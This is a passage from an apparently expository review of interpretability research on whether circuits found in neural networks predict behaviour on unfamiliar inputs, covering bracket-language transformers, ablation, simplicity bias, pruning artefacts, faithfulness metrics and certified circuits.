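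Changing the type of network had an even larger effect. Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older design that reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a running memory. Every LSTM rejected more than 60% of the unfamiliar strings, so none learned Equal-Count.

### Predicting the rule from attention patterns

Li and colleagues looked inside the networks for signs of the rule each would follow on unfamiliar strings. Each network produces its output at a marker after the last bracket, so they examined how much weight each attention head put on every earlier position from that marker.

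A string breaks the Nested rule at position j if more brackets have closed than opened by that point (o(j) < c(j)). Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if its weights separated these violating positions from the rest on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position. The weights separate them if, for some threshold t, every violating position gets a weight of at least t and every other position gets less, or the reverse. For example, the third and fourth positions of the familiar string `()))` are violations. A head that gives each of them 35% of its weight and each of the first two 15% separates them with a threshold of 20%.

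No network with one layer had a hierarchical head. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head leaned towards Nested, meaning that they rejected more than half of the unfamiliar strings. About a third of the networks that leaned towards Nested had no such head. These results imply that roughly 70% of the 180 networks leaned towards Nested, including a little under half of those without a hierarchical head. The head was therefore informative, but finding one raised the probability that a network leaned towards Nested only from roughly 70% to 96%.

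In a revised version of the paper, the researchers made a harder comparison by scoring three ways of ranking networks that they had not used to set up the prediction. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen Nested network ranks above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Basis for the prediction | Similar networks | Networks with settings not seen before |
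|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Layers, heads and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

A record of the settings used to produce the networks predicted the rule better than examining the networks' internals did, as long as the researchers had already tried those settings. For new settings, the record was almost useless, while the internal evidence kept much of its predictive value. The case of new settings matters more when judging a single large model, because nobody will have trained dozens of others like it.

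The revised paper also repeats the experiment with language, analysing 79 transformers trained to turn statements into questions. The networks differed essentially only in their random starting points and data order. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and another moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Both turn "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into the right question. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the first rule gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" All 79 networks were perfect on familiar sentences but again split between the two rules on unfamiliar ones. Of the networks with an attention head that focused on the main auxiliary, 76% mostly followed the second, grammatical rule.

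### What ablation missed

If a hierarchical head carries out the Nested rule, disabling that head should push a network towards Equal-Count. Li and colleagues tested this by making every head spread its attention evenly over all the positions it could use, which removes any attention pattern but leaves the rest of the network intact.

When the researchers removed the heads' attention pattern, accuracy on familiar strings fell by an average of only 0.5% in the first version of the paper and 0.6% in the revised one. On unfamiliar strings the effects were often large, and their direction depended on the type of head. Some hierarchical heads consistently put more weight on violations. As one would expect, removing the pattern made networks with these heads less likely to follow Nested. Other heads, which the researchers call sign-matching, put more weight on violations only if the string ends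 with too many closing brackets, and on the remaining positions otherwise. Removing the pattern made networks with these heads more likely to follow Nested, so the heads interfered with the rule even though their presence was a good sign that a network followed it.

The correlation between ablation's effects on familiar and unfamiliar accuracy was only 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that networks contain backup circuits that compensate for the ablated component on familiar strings but become unreliable on others. They conclude that an ablation with no effect is only weak evidence that the component is unimportant. Researchers usually leave out of a circuit whatever they can ablate without harm. Here, that practice could have excluded attention patterns that strongly affected the answers to unfamiliar strings.

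A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on unfamiliar ones, so an accurate description of their behaviour on familiar strings would have been wrong for unfamiliar ones. In the English experiment, by contrast, ablating the heads that focused on the main auxiliary changed accuracy on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average. The bracket networks therefore show that prediction and causation can conflict, but not that they do so in general.

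### A rule that appeared only on unfamiliar strings

The networks in the third cluster accepted strings that began with an opening bracket and rejected all others, so they followed neither of the two rules. They rejected about 55% of the unfamiliar strings because that share began with a closing bracket.

This first-symbol rule is simpler than Equal-Count, but it can't be how the networks handled familiar strings. It correctly accepts every properly nested string, since they all start with an opening bracket, but it wrongly accepts half of the others. It would therefore score 75% on the familiar data, whereas these networks scored at least 99%. They must have contained some other procedure that worked on familiar strings and lost its influence on unfamiliar ones.

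Li and colleagues hypothesise that the first-symbol rule survives in a vestigial circuit that was useful early in training and that the network later learned to suppress, though the suppression fails on unfamiliar strings. Two observations support this. Many one-layer networks seemed to pass through a first-symbol phase during training before settling on Equal-Count. The rule also survived to the end only in networks trained without weight decay, as expected if weight decay gradually removes circuits that no longer lower the loss. Of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay, 18 ended up with the rule according to the revised paper, compared with 12 in the earlier version. The researchers did not isolate the circuit, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

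Whatever the cause, these networks' mistakes are harder to predict than those of networks that follow Equal-Count everywhere. If we correctly described how an Equal-Count network handles familiar strings, we could predict its mistakes on unfamiliar ones. The same method would lead us to predict the wrong mistakes for a first-symbol network, because it follows a different rule on unfamiliar strings.

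All these results come from tiny networks and artificial data. Li and colleagues knew both candidate rules in advance and could train hundreds of networks to learn which signs went with which rule. They expect the same analysis to be harder in larger models, where individual heads matter less and nobody has a list of the rules the model might be following.

### Shortcuts in images and games

Researchers had seen networks learn simple but unintended rules well before these experiments. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) used artificial datasets in which features of different complexity could each predict the label. The networks relied entirely on the simplest feature, even when the more complex ones were more accurate. Neither combining several networks nor training them on inputs designed to cause errors solved the problem.

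A year later, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reported a similar failure in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent trained by trial and error earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and going to the end earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles skilfully, but it often pursued the wrong goal, running past the coin to the end of the level.

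More varied training reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing coins at random in the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere. The training had to include cases in which the two goals required different actions, but it did not have to cover every coin position.

Such cases may be too rare to affect ordinary training, which maximises the average reward. If the coin is away from the end in one level out of 1,000, an agent that always runs to the end loses at most 0.1% of the average reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a method that instead tries to minimise the largest expected regret over the possible distributions of levels. Regret is the gap between the reward an agent gets and the best it could have got. An agent that runs past the coin has high regret in those levels,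 however rare they are. The paper proves that an idealised version of this training is robust to the problem and that ordinary training is not. But the training still has to find these levels, which is easier in a game that can generate them than in most real tasks.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, used description length to predict when a network will give up a shortcut. They apply the two-part code to training, which on their account picks the rule p with the smallest value of

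$$L(p) + N\,d(p)$$

where L(p) is the rule's length in bits, N is the number of training examples, and d(p) is the average number of extra bits per example needed to correct its predictions. The intended rule overtakes a simpler shortcut when

$$N > \frac{L(\text{intended}) - L(\text{shortcut})}{d(\text{shortcut}) - d(\text{intended})}$$

For instance, suppose the intended rule takes 5,000 bits to describe and the shortcut takes 1,000. If the shortcut needs an extra 0.1 bits per example to encode the data, the switch to the intended rule should come at 40,000 examples. If only one example in 1,000 separates the rules, and the shortcut needs 10 extra bits for that example, the average difference is 0.01 bits and the switch should come at 400,000. No string in Li and colleagues' training set separated Equal-Count from Nested, so the average difference is zero and no amount of such data would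 make the longer rule the better choice.

Marty and colleagues tested the formula on images of handwritten digits. The networks had to tell whether a digit was below or above five, and could use its shape, which was the intended feature, or its colour, which was an easier but unreliable clue. The researchers estimated the description lengths and predicted how much data it would take for the networks to switch features. Across all their experiments, including those described below with a different clue, the predicted and actual amounts had a correlation of 0.976.

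The second set of experiments is the best evidence in this line of work for the value of simplicity. The unreliable clue was a set of watermarks, which predicted the label very accurately but took many bits to memorise. With a moderate amount of data, the networks used the digit's shape, but with much more they switched to the watermarks, which would fail on images from elsewhere. A preference for short descriptions had kept them from using a complicated wrong rule until there was enough data for the rule's accuracy to outweigh its complexity.

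Simplicity favours the intended rule when the competing rules are more complicated, but counts against it when a simpler one fits almost as well. A researcher who finds a simple mechanism can't tell from that alone which case applies. The formula can help if they can list the competing rules and estimate their lengths, as Marty and colleagues could. Each candidate rule in those experiments used a separate feature, but Marty and colleagues acknowledge that features in real tasks overlap and are each only partly reliable.

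### Is a simple wrong rule easier to catch?

Someone who favours simple mechanisms can accept all these results and still argue that a simple wrong rule is better than a complicated one, because people can find and fix it. This argument has considerable merit.

Simple wrong rules tend to fail often outside the familiar data. Equal-Count gets about 16% of all strings of 20 brackets wrong, so testing 18 random strings gives a better than 95% chance of finding an error. If a network instead followed Nested with a complicated exception affecting one string in a million, it would take about three million tests to have the same chance of finding an error. The errors of a simple rule also have an obvious common cause, so developers can see what data to add.

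A simple rule is also easy to check by reasoning. Once Gao and colleagues had described the list-closing circuit, they could use its formula to predict which lists would cause failures instead of searching at random. The formula divides by the number of tokens, which is clearly the wrong way to measure depth. The same kind of check can also show that a rule is correct, as it did with the trigonometric formula for modular addition.

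But the tests have to include strings on which the rules give different answers. A million tests on strings like those in Li and colleagues' training set would not have revealed the difference. A perfect score on familiar inputs also gives developers little reason to look further, so a simple wrong rule that fits all the familiar data can be harder to suspect than a messy one that makes a few mistakes.

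A circuit can also fail to reproduce the network's mistakes. Researchers often choose circuits by how well they do a task, which can favour a circuit that does it better than the network. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examined whether circuits found by existing methods reproduce the mistakes that networks make naturally, and found that they did in some settings but not in others. A circuit that gives the right answer where the network gives the wrong one can't explain the mistake, and someone who read the rule from it might conclude that the network follows the intended rule when it does not. The list-closing circuit avoided this problem because the researchers checked its predicted failures in the full network.

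A tester can sometimes catch a wrong rule without knowing the circuit. Lee and colleagues describe detecting generalisation failures as a significant challenge for current interpretability, and suggest using changes to an input that should not affect the output. For example, a comment before a Python list should not affect how the list closes. A tester who added random comments and compared the outputs could have found the stray-bracket error without knowing about averages or thresholds. Knowing the circuit makes the search much shorter, but the tester still needs to know from the intended rule which changes should be harmless.

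The reply is therefore strongest for tasks like closing lists, where people can write down the intended rule and compare it with the one they find. It is much weaker for tasks like giving medical advice. Even if researchers described exactly which features of a question make a model recommend seeing a doctor, doctors might still disagree about whether those are the right features.

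## Is the compact circuit the network's own computation?

Comparing a circuit's rule with the intended rule helps only if the network follows the circuit's rule. OpenAI's researchers checked this for their list-closing circuit by testing its predicted failures on the full network, but such a test is not a standard part of finding circuits. Usually a researcher or a search algorithm picks a circuit because it is small and does the task well. Selecting for these qualities can produce a circuit that the network does not use.

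### A circuit for a nonsense task

In February 2026, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme replicated OpenAI's experiments with sparse networks. Again, the sparse networks tended to have smaller circuits than a dense network that performed equally well, and their circuits looked easy to interpret. The researcher then examined pruning, the step that removes nodes until only a small circuit remains. Pruning was suspect because earlier work had found that similar methods can get good results on image tasks even from an untrained network with random weights.

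One task used sentences of the form "when [name] [does something]," which the circuit had to continue with "he" or "she". About ten nodes were enough. The researcher then changed the right answers to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A network trained on simple stories would not learn to continue sentences this way, yet pruning still produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. Pruning had therefore combined the network's own nodes into a circuit that does something the network does not do.

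This is less surprising given how many circuits the search could choose from. A network with 3,000 nodes contains about 7 × 10⁷¹ different sets of 30, so stating which set to keep takes about 239 bits. The task used only ten names, and sorting them into two groups takes ten bits. The circuit also has to make "is" and "when" likelier than all other words, but specifying the circuit still takes far more bits than specifying the task. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the circuit is the network's own computation, unlike in the case for confidence, where a 200-bit rule fitted 10,000 labels and could not have done so by luck.

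The nonsense task needed three times as many nodes as the real one, which the researcher found somewhat reassuring. This suggests using nonsense tasks as a control. If the circuit for a real task is much smaller than any that pruning can find for a comparable nonsense task, it is better evidence of a real mechanism than if the two were similar in size.

Circuits for sensible tasks also differed from the network. In the full network, one attention head put most of its weight on the name. The pruned pronoun circuit contained none of the nodes that compute those weights, so the same head spread its attention evenly over the sentence. The circuit still worked because its remaining information-carrying nodes were strongly active on names and hardly active elsewhere, so an even average still contained the information about the name. Someone who studied only this circuit would miss that the full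 network attends mainly to the name. Another node separated questions from statements in the pruned circuit, but in the full network its activity at the end of a sentence did not predict whether it was a question.

### Circuits that follow a different rule

The most important test for unfamiliar inputs used sentences with two names, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be the pronoun that matches the first name. The researcher pruned the network using only sentences whose two names had opposite genders, so two rules fit all of them.

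| First name | Second name | Match the first name | Take the opposite of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | Mia | him | him |
| Mia | Leo | her | her |
| Leo | Samuel | him | her |
| Mia | Rita | her | him |

On sentences with two names of the same gender, the full network gave the right pronoun a mean probability of 0.81, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. The researcher ran pruning 100 times, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data, and 77 runs reached a low loss. Many of the 77 circuits did the task well on the sentences used to find them but gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences, the opposite of what the full network does.

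The same ambiguity arose with Equal-Count and Nested, but during training, when the network could have learned either rule. In the pronoun task, the network had already learned one rule, and the ambiguity returned because the researcher searched for the circuit using a narrow set of sentences. Adding same-gender sentences would presumably have removed most of the bad circuits, but only someone who had already thought of both rules would know to add them. Repeating the search is an easier safeguard. If two runs produce circuits that give different outputs on new inputs, at least one of the circuits does not describe the network.

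These experiments used small networks and three simple tasks. They are evidence against the pruning method, not against training sparse networks, as the researcher also noted. Part of the problem was the goal of making circuits as small as possible for a given loss. Replacing removed nodes with zeros gave smaller circuits than replacing them with averages, so the researcher switched to zeros early on. Averages might have given more faithful circuits, but those circuits would have had about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun.

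### Cancellation and a possible repair

In the discussion of these results, a researcher who works on splitting networks into simpler parts reported a similar problem. A search that can remove many nodes from a large network can reach almost any result by removing important nodes whose effects cancel out.

Suppose four components add 4, 3, −3 and −2 to the lead of "him" over "her", for a total lead of 2. A circuit with only the first and last components also gives a lead of 2, so it looks perfectly faithful. But a search that rewarded the answer "her" would just as easily find a circuit with only the third and fourth components, which gives a lead of −5.

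The suggested repair is to remove random selections of the components outside the circuit, rather than all of them at once, and require the circuit's answer to stay the same each time. In the example, the circuit made of 4 and −2 fails this test. Removing only the −3 raises the lead to 5, but removing only the 3 lowers it to −1, which changes the answer. Ordinary ablation missed the importance of both components because it removed them together, and their effects cancel.

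A stricter version uses an adversary, an algorithm that searches for the selection of outside components that does the most damage. Without a restriction, the adversary could break even a faithful circuit. For example, if 1,000 outside components each shifted the lead by 0.01, up or down, with no pattern from one sentence to the next, the adversary could leave in only the 500 or so that lower the lead on a given sentence and reduce it by about 5. The researcher's group therefore makes the adversary choose one selection for a whole batch of inputs, so that it cannot adapt to the noise in each. The group uses this scheme to train its own decompositions, but experiments are needed to determine whether it would also repair pruning in sparse networks.

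The test would not have caught every problem above, because it also uses a chosen set of sentences. If every sentence has names of opposite genders, a circuit can pass under random removals and still follow the wrong rule. But the random removals would make it harder for such a circuit to pass, because the network's real computation for matching the first name would be among the components outside the circuit and would sometimes be running.

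### Simplified versions of a bracket-matching network

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* that a mismatch with the network can also arise without any search over nodes. They trained two-layer transformers on properly nested strings with 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. To predict the type of the next closing bracket, a network had to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The trained networks were almost perfect on strings with new arrangements of brackets and about 75% accurate on strings nested more deeply than those in training.

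The mechanism resembles one that people had written by hand for this task. The first layer works out the nesting depth at each position. The second layer's attention head then uses depth to find the matching bracket. To compute its weights, the head compares two lists of 32 numbers, a query from the current position and a key from each position it can use. The researchers simplified this comparison in three ways and put each simplified head back into the network:

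- Dimension reduction kept only the few directions in which queries and keys varied most across 1,000 training strings.
- Clustering replaced each query and key with the nearest of a small number of typical ones, also taken from training strings.
- One-hot attention gave all the weight to the single position with the highest score, and did not depend on any data.

The simplified network, with four dimensions instead of 32, made the same prediction as the original on nearly 100% of familiar strings. The two often disagreed on new arrangements, where the original was still almost perfect. A researcher who trusted the simplified version would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

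An even number of symbols always lies between a bracket and its partner, so whether a depth is odd or even is a prominent feature of the queries and keys. The simplification kept the largest differences among them, which preserved this feature but blurred finer ones, such as the difference between depth 4 and depth 6. The simplified head therefore tended to choose a bracket an even number of positions away from the correct one. This rarely changed the prediction on familiar strings.

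The simplified version also did poorly on strings nested 11 or 12 levels deep, even with eight dimensions, though the original network often succeeded on them. The researchers had fitted the simplification to strings nested no more than ten levels deep. The network seems to use additional directions to separate deeper levels, and the simplification dropped them.

One-hot attention caused the opposite error. It matched the original on everything except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. At those depths, the original head often gives the right bracket the highest weight but also puts more weight on others. For example, it might put 40% on the right bracket and 30% on each of two brackets of another type, so the wrong type gets 60% of the total. One-hot attention raises the 40% to 100%, which removes the cause of the mistake. A researcher who relied on one-hot attention would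 expect the network to be right on strings it gets wrong.

The problem also appeared in larger transformers trained on Java functions, though it depended on the kind of prediction. After dimension reduction, the simplified and original networks agreed less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go code than on Java. The gap was widest for words that had appeared earlier in the function. When one head that copies such words was simplified, agreement was 75% on Java and as low as 61% on another language. The gap was smaller for spaces and common keywords, which the network can often predict from the surrounding characters. Deeper nesting in Java produced no clear gap, perhaps because other clues also help predict the brackets in real code.

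Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the simplification to a wider range of inputs might help. They compare this with research on the retina, where scientists who used simple bars and grids could never have discovered that some cells respond only to an object moving differently from its background. A wider range of inputs would not, however, recover important features that vary little.

### The conditions in which a circuit runs

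In both the pruning and the bracket experiments, part of a network runs under conditions that never occur in the full network. A component's output depends on its inputs, so removing other components can change that output even if the component's own parameters stay the same.

Layer normalisation can make a pruned circuit favour the right answer more strongly than the full network does, even when the circuit writes a weaker signal. Most transformers repeatedly divide the list of numbers at each position by its overall size. Suppose the full network writes a signal of 0.5 in favour of the right answer, and the whole list has a size of 10. After division, the signal is 0.05. If the pruned circuit writes a signal of only 0.2, but the list's size has fallen to 2, the signal after division is 0.1, twice that of the full network.

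In the replication of OpenAI's work, pruning did shrink these lists. When the researcher held each divisor at its value in the full network, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. These circuits did better on same-gender sentences for the larger of two networks, but worse for the smaller one. Fixing the divisors therefore removes one way for a circuit to look better than it is, but it doesn't make the circuit faithful.

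The effect can also mislead researchers when they choose between circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored pairs of same-sized circuits in two ways. The first score, a common measure of faithfulness, compares the circuit's probabilities with the full network's on 100 prompts. The second is how often the circuit gives the network's own answer, right or wrong, on 100 other prompts. (For a task about comparing years, they counted valid answers instead.) A pair is misranked when the circuit with the better first score has the worse second score.

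The circuits came from four automated methods. ACDC goes through the connections one at a time and removes each one whose removal barely changes the output. EAP and EAP-IG use gradients to estimate how important each connection is, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. The table covers four tasks in pretrained language models. Each entry gives the share of circuit pairs that the faithfulness score misranked and, in brackets, how many percentage points worse the better-scoring circuit was on average in those pairs.

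| Method | Removed signals replaced from another prompt | Replaced with averages | Replaced with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Replacing removed signals with those from another prompt, known as resampling, is the mildest of the three methods because the signals at least occur naturally. Even so, the worse circuit got the better score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, though it was only about one or two percentage points worse. The gap was sometimes large when signals were replaced with zeros. When the researchers made their own pairs by swapping components in a known circuit that compares years, the worse circuit got the better score 53.4% of the time with zeros, and it was on average 25.5 points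 worse.

Some misranking is unavoidable because the two scores measure different things. A tiny change in probability can flip an answer when two words are almost tied, while a large change may not flip it when one word is far ahead. Geng and colleagues tested whether the altered surroundings also contribute. They selected 100 misranked pairs whose error persisted on new prompts, left both circuits unchanged, and restored some of the outside signals to their values in the full network. For 96 of the pairs, they found a set of signals that, when restored, made the score rank the better circuit first, both on the prompts used to find the set and on new ones. In 60 cases a very small set was enough, typically the signals entering a single component.

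A signal that is normal in its own prompt can disrupt a circuit when it is inserted into another prompt. In the circuit for Mary and John, for example, a head might receive part of its input from a sentence about John and the rest from a sentence about three other people. No real sentence produces that mixture, and a circuit may do well because it can handle the mixture rather than because the network uses that circuit.

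The experiment's standard for the better circuit also comes from runs with replaced signals, so a "worse" circuit reproduces fewer answers under those conditions but may still have the right mechanism. A published circuit for completing Python documentation matched the full network's answers only 34% of the time. The circuit may be incomplete, or the test may disrupt it, and the score alone is not enough to determine which. Restoring signals does not solve the problem, because they might carry information that the circuit should have computed itself.

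### Several explanations for one network

Even with better tests, more than one explanation could pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could list every possible circuit. One network computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and 85 circuits within it gave the right answer every time.

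Each circuit also had many interpretations. Suppose that a neuron's activity is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, about 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. If we count activity above 0.3 as "true", the neuron computes "A or B". If we set the boundary at 0.7, it computes "A and B". Both readings are consistent with everything the neuron does, and they lead to different accounts of the later neurons:

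$$(A \text{ or } B) \text{ and not } (A \text{ and } B) \qquad\text{or}\qquad (A \text{ and not } B) \text{ or } (B \text{ and not } A)$$

The 85 circuits had about 536 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total. Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network also gave more than one answer. The researchers tried two candidate algorithms and found both, in 159 different places or arrangements. In further experiments, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation.

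Preferring the simplest explanation helps little here. Méloux and colleagues report that they could not single out one explanation by its sparsity, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because the network had fewer spare parts, but the effect levelled off after four functions.

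How much this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. The two formulas above agree on all four combinations of inputs, so someone who only wants to predict the network's answers to those inputs can use either. The researchers acknowledge this practical view. The choice matters if someone wants to edit the network, or if the inputs can take values for which the explanations differ. In the pronoun task, the two rules agreed on every sentence used in the search but gave opposite answers on same-gender sentences. Having several explanations undermines confidence about unfamiliar inputs only if the explanations disagree on those inputs.

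### Different circuits, one mechanism

Explanations that look different may agree, and there is good evidence for this in real language models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, so that after "A B C D … A B C" the right answer is "D". The researchers grouped words by frequency, from rare to very common, and searched for circuits separately in each group and in a mixed one. Three runs of each search produced 75 circuits in total.

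The circuits looked quite different. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three repetitions for the same group of words. If each circuit represented a separate mechanism, a circuit for rare words should do poorly on common ones. The researchers tested this in several ways:

- They took connections found for only one group of words and added them to the connections found for every group. This raised accuracy on the other groups by 81% to 97% as much as on the group itself.
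- They kept the connections found in at least three of the five conditions. In the four larger models, these made up at least 99% of the difference between the connections common to all conditions and a full circuit.
- They moved internal activity from a sequence of words in one frequency group into a sequence from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the transplanted activity at least 94% of the time.

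To check that these tests could detect separate mechanisms, the researchers also trained small transformers to copy under one cue and recall a memorised answer under another. The same procedure correctly found a difference between the two mechanisms. The 75 circuits therefore most likely arise because the models have redundant routes for one computation, and each search happens to keep some routes and discard others.

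Unstable circuits are therefore weaker evidence of unreliable explanations, but the change of input tested was mild. Rare and common words both occur in training, and the four larger models did the task almost equally well with either. There is also reason to distrust some high scores, because many studies keep all of a component's outgoing connections once they have selected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this practice raised the apparent accuracy of the connections common to all conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points. The increase was largest in the largest model, where most of the apparent accuracy came from connections outside the common set.

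Conversely, one faithful circuit can contain two mechanisms. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and looked for a single circuit in Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B. On the same scale as loss recovered, where 1 matches the full model, the mixed circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. A circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Nearly all the mixed circuit's connections came from one or the other of these separate circuits. It had combined two procedures, which could not be seen from its high scores.

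The same researchers then varied individual tasks, for example by adding a third person to the sentences about Mary and John or asking about the eighth box instead of the first. They found a circuit for each version of a task and tested it on the other version. Of 136 pairs of circuits across three models, both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one in 86 and neither in 7. In one model, the circuit for the first box scored 0.93 on questions about that box and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

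The two studies are compatible. Changing word frequency did not change the computation, but changing the task's structure often did. Researchers had to run each circuit on the other inputs and compare it with the full model to learn this, because neither the circuit's connections nor its score on the inputs used to find it would have shown the result. Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples by which connections seem important, then searching for a separate circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about where mechanisms differ.

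### What a certified circuit guarantees

One remedy for unstable search results is to keep only the components that searches find consistently. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) turned this into a method with a mathematical guarantee. To find a circuit that recognises crocodiles, they start with 50 photographs of crocodiles, delete each one with a probability of 60%, and run an ordinary circuit search on the rest. They repeat this 1,000 times. A component enters the certified circuit if there is strong statistical evidence that more than 95% of such searches would include it. If searches almost never include a component, the method certifies that it is outside the circuit. The method makes no decision about the remaining components, but leaves them out too.

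The guarantee follows from simple counting. Changing one photograph affects only the searches that used it, which is 40% of them. In the worst case, all of these drop the component, and its share falls from 95% to 55%, which is still a majority. In general, let p be the probability of deleting each example and τ the required share. Changing r examples affects at most 1 − pʳ of the searches, so the majority is safe if

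$$\tau - (1 - p^{\,r}) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, this holds for r = 1 but not for r = 2. The certificate for images therefore covers one added, removed or replaced photograph. For each certified component, there is 99.9% confidence that most searches would still make the same decision after such a change. However, the component might no longer reach the 95% needed for a new certificate.

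For tasks in GPT-2 small, the certificates covered between 8 and 59 changes to a set of 100 prompts. These larger numbers required deleting 95% or 99% of the prompts before each search, so a typical search used between one and five prompts. If searches select a component from almost any single prompt, they will still select it after many changes to the set.

The certificate does not cover faithfulness or unfamiliar inputs. If nearly all the photographs show water, searches may consistently include a component that responds to water, and the method will certify it. The method would also certify a mechanism the network does not use if searches consistently selected it.

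Anani and colleagues therefore tested transfer by running each circuit alone on images of its own class, both from the original collection and from others that differ from it in various ways. The table gives the average accuracy for a standard image classifier, using the best circuit size for each collection.

| Images | Full network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original collection | 78% | 83% | 95% |
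| Blurred images | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| Unusual backgrounds, poses and weather | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| Natural images chosen because they fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% |

Certified circuits were smaller than ordinary ones and transferred better. When the researchers repeated the search on a new dataset, the certified circuits also tended to overlap more with their originals than ordinary circuits did. In the digital watch class, the components that certification removed often responded to hands and wrists. These results support the idea that unstable components tend to reflect accidents of the dataset.

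It is much weaker evidence that the circuits describe the network. Because the researchers tested each circuit only on images of its own class, a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. A circuit that describes the network should also fail where the network fails, but on the images chosen to fool classifiers, the certified circuits are right 94% of the time and the full network is right 7% of the time.

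## Does the computation left out take over on unfamiliar inputs?

The certified circuits do well on images that fool the full network. This may be because the computation outside the circuits overrides them on these images, or only because the researchers switched off everything else. To tell which explanation is right, we need to know how much the left-out computation changes the network's answer, and on which inputs.

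### When the remainder decides

Suppose a network chooses between a right and a wrong answer, and let s(x) be the right answer's lead in logits on input x. We can write

$$s(x) = m(x) + r(x)$$

where m(x) is the lead that the circuit produces alone and r(x) is the remainder's contribution, meaning whatever we have to add to get the full network's lead. The network and the circuit give different answers when r(x) has the opposite sign to m(x) and is larger. The following figures are invented.

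| Input | Mechanism | Remainder | Full network's lead | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5 | −0.5 | 4.5 | right |
| Unfamiliar | 0.4 | −1.5 | −1.1 | wrong |

The remainder has tripled, but the fall in the mechanism's score matters more. Even if the remainder had stayed at −0.5, the lead would have been −0.1 and the answer would still have changed. If the mechanism's score had stayed at 5, the remainder would have had to grow more than tenfold to change the answer. A remainder can therefore determine the answer without growing, if the mechanism's signal weakens. The signal in the list-closing circuit weakens as lists get longer, because it is an average over all the tokens.

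Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured the leads of GPT-2 small and its 26-head circuit on the sentences about Mary and John. They used the original type of sentence and versions that mention Mary two or three times, with 200 sentences of each type. Subtracting the circuit's lead from the full model's gives the remainder.

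| Sentences | Full network | Circuit alone | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.365 |
| Mary appears twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | −0.604 |
| Mary appears three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | −1.947 |

On average, the remainder went from slightly helping the right answer to cancelling 61% of the circuit's lead. However, part of this change comes from how researchers run a circuit alone. In the original sentences, the only input that mattered to the heads that detect repeated names came from the second "John", so researchers replace the heads' other inputs with averages. In the new sentences, this replacement prevents the heads from detecting that "Mary" is repeated too, so the circuit suppresses only "John" and gets nearly every sentence right. Wang and colleagues had seen that in the full network, the heads that suppress "John" also respond to the second "Mary".

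The value of r(x) therefore depends on how researchers silence the rest of the network. The left-out computation still mattered here. When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits using the new sentences, they found all the same heads plus extra connections from the added names. Those connections had almost no effect on the original sentences, so the original circuit omitted them.

### Errors that circuits do not reproduce

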